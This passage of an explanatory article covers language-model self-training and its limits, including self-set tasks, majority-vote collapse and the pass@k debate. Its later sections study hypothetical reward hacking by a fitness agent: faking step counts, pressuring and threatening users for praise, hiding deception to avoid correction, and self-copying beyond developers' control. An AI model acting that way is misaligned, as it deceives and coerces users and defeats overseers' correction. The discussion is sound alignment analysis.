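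If the wrong labels in a batch have unrelated causes, they push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. The useful part of the update grows in proportion to the number of questions, *B*, while the errors grow only in proportion to √*B*. Going from 64 questions to 256 makes the useful part four times as large and the errors twice as large, which halves the errors relative to the useful part. In the first batch used to train a 4-billion-parameter model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

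Wilson and colleagues then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. If each label has an independent chance *ε* of being flipped, the expected update is (1 − 2*ε*) times the correct one. With 30% of labels flipped, the expected update is therefore 0.4 times as large but points in the same direction, and their measurements agreed. When they instead flipped 30% of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, the update no longer pointed in the correct direction.

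So whether the wrong labels have something in common matters more than how many there are. A slip in one multiplication does little harm, but no batch would be large enough to cancel out a habit of dropping the carry in every multiplication, or a misconception that the model picked up from thousands of web pages. Even without such a habit, voting only partly replaces real answers. The run that trained on correct answers still got the majority answer right on a larger share of new problems.

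### Rising scores, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, continued majority-vote training long enough for it to fail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths on existing problems, so the model supplied only the answers. It made 32 attempts at each problem. On two of the three problem sets, its accuracy on new problems roughly matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

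The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 competition problems and is harder. The self-trained model at first kept pace with the model trained on correct answers, which continued to improve throughout. But the self-trained model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed just as the reward it gave itself rose sharply. Its output became nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

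Under this reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every question, because all 32 attempts will always agree. This error is shared across questions, so a larger batch would not cancel it.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found the same pattern in other models. Of the models tested, only those specialised in maths improved with majority voting. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output. The paper also tested self-certainty, which rewards a model for being confident in what it writes, and training collapsed in every setting.

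Bad labels alone didn't have this effect. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in maths and science with 70% of the answers replaced, though Llama models got worse at 50%. The damage seems to come from an answer key that changes along with the model, because the model can then raise its reward by changing the key.

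One remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried supports this reading. They had the original model vote on every problem once, before training, and kept those answers fixed. Training stayed stable, and the results were about as good as with fresh votes. Using only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, as did stopping at the peak. The team could find the peak by holding back 1% of the problems and checking the model against the known answers to them, so this method still needs a few labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a further safeguard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold. The survey also points out that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

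The starting model matters as well. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to learn from its own answers under majority voting. It did much better after training on outside material, which consisted of further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of maths text, followed by training on worked solutions that showed the reasoning.

### A reward from the model's own probabilities

Voting doesn't work for a request such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding", because no two answers will match. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), whose first author also led R-Zero, instead derives the reward from the probabilities that a model gives to its own words.

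A Proposer writes a request and a short hint. A second model, the Generator, answers the request without seeing the hint. The system then works out how probable the Generator would have found that same answer if it had seen the hint. For a request *q*, a hint *h* and an answer made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, the reward is the average drop in log-probability per token:

*δ* = average of [log π(token | *q*, earlier tokens) − log π(token | *q*, *h*, earlier tokens)].

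*δ* is 0 if the hint makes no difference and log 2, or about 0.69, if it halves the probability of every token. A large *δ* suggests that the request was difficult and that the hint contained something the Generator was missing. For the wedding toast, a hint to build the speech around one childhood story might make the original string of compliments much less likely.

The Generator then answers again with the hint in view. Training with direct preference optimisation makes the hinted answer more likely and the unhinted answer less likely, even when no hint is present. The Generator is meant to end up answering as if it had already been given the hint.

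The gains were small and uneven. After two rounds, the average of seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model improved on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, from 7.2% to 12.4%, but got slightly worse at chat. The Llama model improved at chat but still solved fewer than 1% of the exam's problems.

The weakness is that *δ* measures how much a hint changes an answer but not whether the change is an improvement. A misleading hint can make the original answer look unlikely, as a good one can. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method, but the strength of that guarantee depends on the hinted answers usually being better.

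The Proposer could also raise its reward with very long hints, so the team penalises hints longer than about 200 characters. They also penalise repeated questions. They reward the Proposer for a large *δ*, but they suspect that hints with a very large *δ* often just give the solution away, so they train the Generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest *δ*.

### A judge that keeps learning

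A model can also grade answers directly. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which extends self-set tasks to agents that search for information, describes an earlier approach called self-rewarding language models. Such a model judges its own outputs, then trains on the resulting preferences. If it favors long, confident answers, it will reward itself for writing them. A separate judge with fixed weights doesn't drift this way, but it stops being useful once the solver has learned every distinction the judge can make.

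*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) trains a Judge alongside the other two roles, the Challenger and the Solver. The Solver's reward is the Judge's score. The Challenger's reward is 1 minus the Solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition, so it learns to set tasks that the Solver handles badly.

The Judge learns from pairs of answers, ranked by how the models produced them. The Judge doesn't rank them itself, because it could then simply reinforce its own preferences. The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, since only the Solver has trained to answer well. An answer built up from smaller parts also counts as better than one written in a single go. For example, a holiday plan that the Solver worked out as a route, then a budget, then bookings would count as better than a plan it wrote all at once.

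Chu and colleagues compared the methods on the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base. These are average scores, with each method at its best round:

| Training | Tasks with a checkable result | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

In these runs, R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two rounds, and the version with a fixed judge levelled off after about three. The full version was still improving when the experiment ended after ten rounds. This is good evidence that a judge needs to keep learning for the solver to keep improving.

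The table also shows that training with the fixed judge produced most of the gain on checkable tasks, 7.8 of the 9.5 points. The judge began as a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, twice as many as the Solver, and had already trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems together. The Solver may therefore have learned some human preferences indirectly, as in RLHF, though nobody labelled anything during J-Zero itself.

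The assumption about which answer is better was often false early on. When the researchers showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, it picked the answer built from parts only 21% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time until the fourth. The figure later rose to between 70% and 80%. For the pairs comparing Solver and Challenger, agreement fell from 88% to about 66% as the tasks became too hard for both. The Judge still worked because one kind of pair was fairly reliable while the other wasn't. Language models also grade the open-ended benchmarks, so those scores mainly show that other models rated the answers highly.

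### Checking what changed in the environment

When agents use software, their work can again be checked against something outside the model. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) has a proposer set tasks by carrying them out. One of its test environments is AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, such as those for payments and to-do lists. The proposer explores the apps, settles on a task, such as paying a friend back for lunch and ticking off the reminder, and does it. The system then saves the resulting state of the apps.

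The solver then starts from the same initial state with only the task description. It gets a reward of 1 if it leaves the apps in a state that matches the saved one. The goal must be reachable, because the proposer has already reached that state. If the proposer only wrote descriptions, there would be no such guarantee.

The proposer can also save states along the way. A solver that fails the whole task but reaches two of three saved states scores two-thirds. Without this partial credit, eight failed attempts would all score zero, even if some had nearly succeeded. The proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver completes half the time, with bonuses for adding intermediate steps and using a variety of actions.

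Explorer-Zero raised the share of AppWorld's test tasks that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model completed from 25.2% to 59.7%, measured by the benchmark's own human-written tests. Using RL on human-written tasks instead raised it to 62.7%. Liu and colleagues also adapted R-Zero to the same apps by treating the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct, but it reached only 47.3%. Explorer-Zero's lead over the adapted R-Zero came from the intermediate steps, since it completed only 45.8% of the tasks without them.

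Self-set tasks worked best as preparation for RL on the human-written tasks, and the model trained this way completed 69.2% of tasks. The gap between self-set and human-written tasks was wider in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where a smaller model reached 85.1% after training on its own tasks and 95.7% after training on human-written ones.

A matching state shows only that the solver achieved what the proposer achieved, not that the proposer's actions matched its own description or that the task was worth doing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks measure whether a task is complete, not whether it is safe or appropriate. In AppWorld, the training check covers only apps that the task mentions and that the proposer changed. An agent that paid the friend and ticked off the reminder, but also deleted the user's notes, could still earn the full reward.

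## Does such training go beyond what humans already supplied?

A model's score can rise after self-training because it has learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or because it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Silver and Sutton expect experience to take AI past what people know, which seems to require the first kind of improvement. Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after RL.

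### One attempt or many

Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would include a correct one:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If a model gets 17 × 24 right in two attempts out of eight, its pass@1 is 0.25 and its pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

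RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k* for large *k*. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but the original model has the higher average pass@*k* from nine attempts onward. With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained one still solves only A.

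Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and visual problems. They compared models trained with verifiable rewards to their base models, meaning the models as they were before RL. These are the percentages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that trained on 2,000 maths problems:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
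|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 training steps helped about as much on new problems as on the training problems. After that, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Given many attempts at the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a similar trained model could solve 19, while its base model could solve those 19 and 4 more.

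With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so luck doesn't explain the result.

The narrowing probably comes from the way RL uses groups of attempts. Yue and colleagues sampled eight attempts per problem in training. If the model solves a hard problem only 2% of the time, all eight attempts will fail in about 85% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the same weights, which can erase a rare method that works on the hard problem.

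Yue and colleagues contrast RL with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions. A distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. The stronger model's solutions gave it new information, while the RL models were told only whether their own attempts were correct.

### The same test on self-play

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether Absolute Zero does better, since its model writes its own coding tasks and so keeps getting new ones. They tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions. Self-play did better than the base model when few attempts were allowed. With many attempts the base model was ahead, but not by a statistically significant margin. Self-play may therefore preserve a model's range better than ordinary RL does, perhaps because the tasks are more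 varied, but the tests showed no sign that it widened that range.

The tasks did get harder. Chae and colleagues took 800 tasks from different points in training and found that the later ones had lower success rates and led to longer answers. But the output became less varied. The model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about each next token, fell sharply in both model sizes, though it stayed higher when the researchers stopped training the proposer.

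In another test, rewarding the proposer most for tasks that the solver gets right half the time, as R-Zero does, lowered accuracy by 2%.

Chae and colleagues add a theoretical argument that self-play can't give a model abilities that its base model lacks. RL reinforces answers that the model produces, so it can't make an answer more likely if the model had no chance of producing it. This is true but rules out very little, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words. AlphaZero's random starting network also had some chance of playing every legal move, but it didn't yet have any skill at chess. The practical limit is how many attempts the trainers can run before the model produces an answer worth reinforcing.

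### Training that did find something new

Partial credit can help when no attempt succeeds. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured patterns on a tape. The team invented a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every test puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each.

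Ordinary RL made no progress because every attempt scored zero. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. After the switch, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Anyone who stopped the run after 400 steps would have concluded that RL couldn't teach this skill.

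In a second set of tasks, which simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and problems that combined skills they had practised separately. They did much worse on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

Training length also mattered in ProRL, a 2025 project. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, prolonged training extended what a model could solve among some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, while progress on other tasks levelled off.

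It is usually hard to know whether a method is new to a model, because nobody can search all of its pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by pretraining a model from scratch on an artificial language. One of its rules might turn *ae* into *c*, and another *bc* into *a*. In pretraining, the model saw only chains of single steps. RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct letter, with no credit for the steps in between.

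Abdulsalam and colleagues made the harder strings too long to reduce one step at a time within the 256-token limit. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none of the 32 hardest. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had found valid shortcuts, such as going from *bae* straight to *a*, which combines the two rules above. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and overtook single steps at around 12,500.

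Training the model to imitate only its own successful attempts helped at first, but then progress stopped. Those attempts often contained invalid steps, and the model copied them too. GRPO compares successes with failures. Invalid steps were more common in the failures, so GRPO made them less likely.

The shortcuts were new procedures made of familiar parts. The tight limit on output also made the problems harder, and the pretrained model might have solved more of them if it had had room to write out every step. The main result still held for a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before RL.

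Agents can also gain information that thinking alone would not provide. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the RL agent solved 81 and its base model solved 77.

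The RL agent gained five questions and lost one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time, so this is weak evidence that RL widened the range of questions the agent could solve. The evidence that RL beat imitation is stronger. A model that copied expert searches for the same 200 training questions could solve only 73 of the test questions. The RL agent could solve nine questions that the imitator couldn't, and the imitator could solve one that the RL agent couldn't.

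A few solutions from outside can also get RL started. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then used ordinary RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL without the teacher lowered it by half a point.

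*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL can help create abilities when search, interaction or new information changes what the model tries, but that reweighting the model's existing attempts isn't enough. This fits the results with the teacher's solutions and the search tool well. The artificial language is a harder case, because the model found its shortcuts with only a reward for the right final letter.

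### What ordinary RL adds

The sceptical result has held up for most ordinary training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 publicly released RL models with the models they started from, on maths and physics problems. When answers were limited to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in score came from whether the model finished within the limit. Given more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap without RL training. Where the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, the gain from RL came mainly from answering correctly more often.

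Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts but the RL model solved added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had seemed to solve and found that only about five (3.5%) were real cases. These numbers are very small, especially since eight failures is a lenient test of whether a problem was out of reach. However, the starting models had already learned to reason from stronger models' solutions, which left less for RL to add.

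Smaller tests gave similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after RL. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and almost a quarter of its single attempts were right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that, after RL, a 14-billion-parameter model did better when allowed up to 16 attempts per problem but worse when allowed 64, though the test used only 30 problems.

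So the disagreement arises partly because the experiments used different kinds of training. RL on questions that need a single answer mostly makes a model more reliable. New abilities have appeared when researchers gave partial credit, trained for much longer on a task the model could not yet do, or added outside information. All of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may be a poor guide to what the leading companies' largest models gain from RL.

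Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability. If a task takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. An agent may therefore become useful for long projects without learning to do any new steps.

### The proofs of 2026

In autumn 2026, systems built on language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, lists several, including the Riemann hypothesis. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, was most surprised by a result about multiplying large grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two *n* × *n* grids takes about *n*³ steps, and people had been finding faster methods since the 1960s. OpenAI's systems found that the best possible exponent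 is exactly 9/4. This required proving that no faster method can exist, which Aaronson had expected to be nearly as hard as P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

One of the proofs settled a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the formula is fairly simple and its value varies enough, at least one bit must substantially influence the result. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until little uncertainty remains. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

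The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof by running its research software on an unreleased Anthropic model (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026). The system had a complete proof on the third day. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every step, and that human experts have since gone through and understood it.

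The proof goes beyond what people had supplied. They had provided the conjecture, the mathematics around it and proofs of many special cases, but no one had proved the full conjecture, although some researchers had built their whole research programmes around it. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved it with some more years, so the proof may be within human ability.

A new proof doesn't settle the argument about pass@*k*, because a system can produce one without RL having widened the range of problems the model can solve. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 10,000. In 20,000 attempts, it has about an 86% chance of finding at least one, and Lean can pick it out from the failures. With a reliable checker, a rare success is enough, so the variety that RL tends to reduce becomes valuable.

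Outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed because little is public about how the developers trained the model. The Chinese news site ifeng reported in *PSI says it proved a major quantum computing conjecture in 3 days with an unreleased Anthropic model* (2026) that PSI didn't disclose which Anthropic model it used and that Anthropic didn't answer Business Insider's request for comment. Aaronson also doesn't know how much PSI's own software contributed. DeepSeek published the number of RL steps and questions used to train R1-Zero, but nobody outside Anthropic can make the same calculation for this undisclosed model.

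The proofs are evidence, at least in mathematics, against Silver's more recent view that the language-model approach will fail. They are compatible with what he and Sutton wrote in 2025, since they claimed only that imitation alone would not be enough. A system that learned from human text and then tested its own attempts against a proof checker would be close to their description of AlphaProof.

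### Should an agent start from human text?

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to mimic what people say and have no goal in the world that could make one prediction better than another. Patel suggested that imitation could still give an agent useful initial knowledge, which RL could then improve. Sutton disagreed because he thinks something counts as knowledge only if an agent can test it against what happens. He pointed out that animals learn without anyone giving them the right answers.

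Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied in a blog post a few days later that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because most of that ability comes from evolution. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy treated pretraining on human text as a crude replacement for it. He agreed that the result is very different from an animal but thought researchers should still take ideas from animals.

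The experiments give each of them some support. Yue and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible pieces of text than moves in Go, so a model that started from random weights would almost never write anything that earned a reward. Pretraining solves that problem, but they think it confines the model afterwards, because attempts that stray far from familiar text are usually nonsense, which RL discourages. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that changing what their model practised in pretraining changed which shortcuts RL could discover later.

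AlphaZero learned board games without human examples, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can learn about the world in general that way. Sutton could be right that human text limits what an agent discovers and still lack a practical way to begin without it.

By September 2026, the discussion had moved towards how well current training methods generalise. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers what technical obstacle might prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said that models might become extremely good at everything people build a training environment for, but not at much else. He considers this unlikely because RL already produces some wider generalisation. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the answer depends on how far today's combination of language models and RL falls short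 of the best possible learner. John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, pointed to models' weaker judgement and their inability to check their own work well enough.

### When no program can check the answer

Many people accept Schulman's last point, whatever they think of pretraining. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verifiable results and open-ended ones. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

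One round of reviews can't show how long the gap will last, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models. But the gap has a good reason, which is that Lean can find one valid proof among thousands of failed attempts and reward the model for it, while no program can reliably do the same for an interesting research question or a wise decision. The survey of training beyond human supervision similarly reports that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general questions than with problems whose answers a program can check.

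Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards, such as a fall in a patient's resting heart rate, to train agents outside mathematics and code. But a lower heart rate is only part of what the patient wants, whereas a proof checker directly tests whether a theorem has been proved.

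## Would user feedback keep the agent's reward on target?

Silver and Sutton want a neural network to choose signals and combine them into a reward for each user, because they don't expect any single measurement to capture what every user wants. For someone learning Spanish, the network might reward good exam results. If it chose badly, the user would report low satisfaction, and the network would change the signals it used. Silver and Sutton think this could "identify and correct any misalignment", or any gap between what the agent pursues and what the user wants. They present the idea as a sketch and allow that other approaches may work too.

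### A loop inside a loop

Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because one learning process runs inside another. They give no equations, but a simple version is easy to write down. Suppose the agent can measure signals *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, such as steps and hours of sleep, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

*r* = *w*₁*g*₁ + *w*₂*g*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*g*ₙ.

The inner process trains the agent on whatever weights *w* are currently in force:

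π(*w*) = the policy that maximises the expected total of *r*.

The outer process chooses the weights by seeing how the user responds to the agent they produce. If *F* is the satisfaction the user reports, then

best *w* = the weights that maximise the expected *F* when the agent follows π(*w*).

The inner process might learn from millions of measurements while the outer process gets one rating a week. Silver and Sutton hope this will let a little human data support a lot of autonomous learning. It also means that a few ratings have to keep a great deal of optimisation aimed at what the user wants.

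### "Improve my fitness" in numbers

Suppose a health assistant has three ways to earn its reward. It can coach the user honestly. It can talk the user into leaving the step tracker on a paint-shaking machine overnight, supposedly to calibrate it. Or it can send reproachful messages, and hint that it will delete a year of training records, until the user gives it top marks and thanks it just to be left in peace. These invented numbers describe a typical week:

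| What the assistant does | Steps recorded per day (thousands) | Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Messages of thanks | Satisfaction reported (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches honestly | 9 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Has a machine shake the tracker | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pressures the user | 6 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

The outer process tries three reward rules in turn, and each time the agent does whatever earns the most:

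| Reward rule | Coaching earns | Shaken tracker earns | Pressure earns | Satisfaction that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per thousand steps | 9 | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.1 point per thousand steps, 1 per beat | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 7 |
| The same, plus 1 point per message of thanks | 7.9 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 10 |

Under the steps-only rule, the agent shakes the tracker with a paint shaker. The user sees 30,000 steps a day on the screen, feels no fitter and reports a 2. The outer process then gives more weight to heart rate, and the agent switches to honest coaching. The proposal's main attraction is that nobody had to foresee the paint shaker or write a rule against it.

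Rewarding thanks would make pressuring users the agent's best strategy for getting reward, even though the signal seems sensible because people tend to thank a helpful assistant. The outer process cannot distinguish a satisfied user from one who was pressured, so when a pressured user reports a 10, it keeps the new rule because 10 is higher than 7.

So the outer loop corrects failures that lower the user's report and rewards those that raise it. Even the shaken tracker would have gone uncorrected if the user had believed the step count and reported a 9. Someone outside the loop could still step in, for instance if the user complained to the company, but the correction would then come from ordinary human oversight rather than from the reward.

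In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest another way to see the plan, in which the user's feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the agent builds the weighted signals to help it earn that reward. Such an agent could aim for the 10 directly, without waiting for the outer process to try rewarding thanks.

### Byrnes's case against the plan

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the brain, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025). He agrees that the most powerful future AI will be RL agents, but he thinks their plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while doing so benefits it, and doesn't care whether people live or die.

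Byrnes begins with reward hacking, and the shaken tracker is one of his examples. In a worse one, an agent rewarded for the user's steps and sleep could force the user to exercise all day and then drug them at night. If a user wanted to learn Spanish over five years, the agent could steal money to pay for tutors, or bribe the examiner. Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrates the same danger with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. Byrnes is not describing today's assistants, because his argument assumes an agent that plans well enough to find such strategies and pursues what its reward function measures, even if its programmers meant something else.

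He thinks feedback doesn't solve this because it is one more measurement that the agent can force or fake. He imagines an outer process that adjusts a hundred weights, and argues that if every setting produces a dangerous agent, it doesn't matter how cleverly the process chooses among them.

In the fitness example, one of the three rules did produce honest coaching, which seems to contradict him, but the agent had only three options. Suppose a more capable assistant could lock the user in a gym and demand praise in exchange for rest. It might record 40,000 steps a day, an eight-beat fall in heart rate, 15 messages of thanks and a satisfaction score of 10. Forced exercise would beat coaching on every signal, so it would earn more reward under any set of positive weights. An outer process that could only adjust those weights would never lead the agent back to coaching.

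The developers could add a penalty for signs of distress. That would help until the agent found a way to hide the distress, and Byrnes expects every such patch to fail. To support this, he gives examples and offers to explain how an agent could game any reward function that someone writes down. This is a good argument against the rewards people have proposed so far, but it doesn't show that every possible reward has such a loophole. Byrnes himself thinks a safe one probably exists.

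Silver and Sutton's neural network could also be much more flexible than a weighted sum. In a later post on learned rewards, *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026), Byrnes points out that when researchers search for the image that an image classifier scores highest for a given object, they get bizarre patterns that look nothing like the object. An agent that is good at maximising a learned reward should likewise end up in strange situations where the network's scores are meaningless. He suggests that a resourceful person paid for years to get high scores from a language model judge would probably learn to trick it.

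The same post questions how much an outer process could search. Evolution produced human drives by trying variations over an enormous number of lives. Developers can't afford millions of large training runs, so they have to write most of the reward function themselves and leave only a few settings to the search. Silver and Sutton's outer process would avoid some of this cost by adjusting the reward while one agent keeps learning, but it would test far fewer alternatives.

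### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that contains no mistake. The reward function has nothing to measure until the agent tries a plan, so the agent compares untried plans using its value function's estimates. These estimates are usually good in familiar situations but may be badly wrong in new ones, and an inventive agent keeps coming up with plans that lead to new ones.

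Researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end, because going right had always earned the same reward as going for the coin. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

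Byrnes's favourite example is that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though their brain's reward system would respond to it strongly. Some alcoholics even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We admire this in a person, but a programmer would worry if an agent rewrote the reward it was supposed to learn from.

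In the discussion below his post, Byrnes concedes that goal misgeneralisation usually corrects itself in an agent that never stops learning. The agent tries a plan, gets less reward than it expected, and its value function improves. A CoinRun agent that kept learning would soon discover that running past the coin earns nothing. This is an advantage of Silver and Sutton's agents over ones that stop learning before release.

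Byrnes makes two exceptions. An agent can take a step that later learning can't undo, such as copying itself beyond its developers' control. It can also avoid the situations that would correct it. A health assistant that wrongly expected a user to hate swimming might never suggest it, and so never learn that it was wrong.

### Planning around the correction

RL researchers already deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it misbehave, switch it off, change something and try again. The outer loop would automate part of this process. Byrnes accepts that the process works well today and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle to get around.

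Suppose the fitness agent is still earning 30 points a week from the shaken tracker, at one point per thousand steps. It foresees that a bad rating will change its reward in four weeks and turn it into an honest coach, after which the tracker will record 9,000 steps a day. By its present rule, a year that includes the correction is worth

4 × 30 + 48 × 9 = 552 points.

If the agent puts two points' worth of effort each week into hiding the machine and keeping the user happy, it nets 28 points a week, or 1,456 over the year. It can prefer the deception without wanting to survive or disliking its user.

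The agent would have a reason to hide something only if it looked a year ahead and judged that year by its present reward. An agent that cared only about this week would have no reason to hide anything. DeepMind researchers have studied a short-sighted design like this, called MONA. But Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals over months and years, and Byrnes agrees that general intelligence probably requires such goals. Nobody has yet built an agent like this, so we can only theorize about how it would weigh a change to its own reward.

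### Why Byrnes worries less about chatbots

Byrnes doesn't think that today's language models are secretly ruthless, because they learn differently from RL agents. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate what it reads, so reading polite replies makes it more likely to write them. An RL agent that watches people being polite learns only that politeness exists and what it tends to achieve. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream but doesn't start wanting to respect queues.

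Most people have that wish. Byrnes attributes it to innate social drives, which make other people's welfare and approval rewarding in themselves. He has spent years trying to work out how the brain produces these drives, and says neither he nor anyone else knows how to write them as a reward function.

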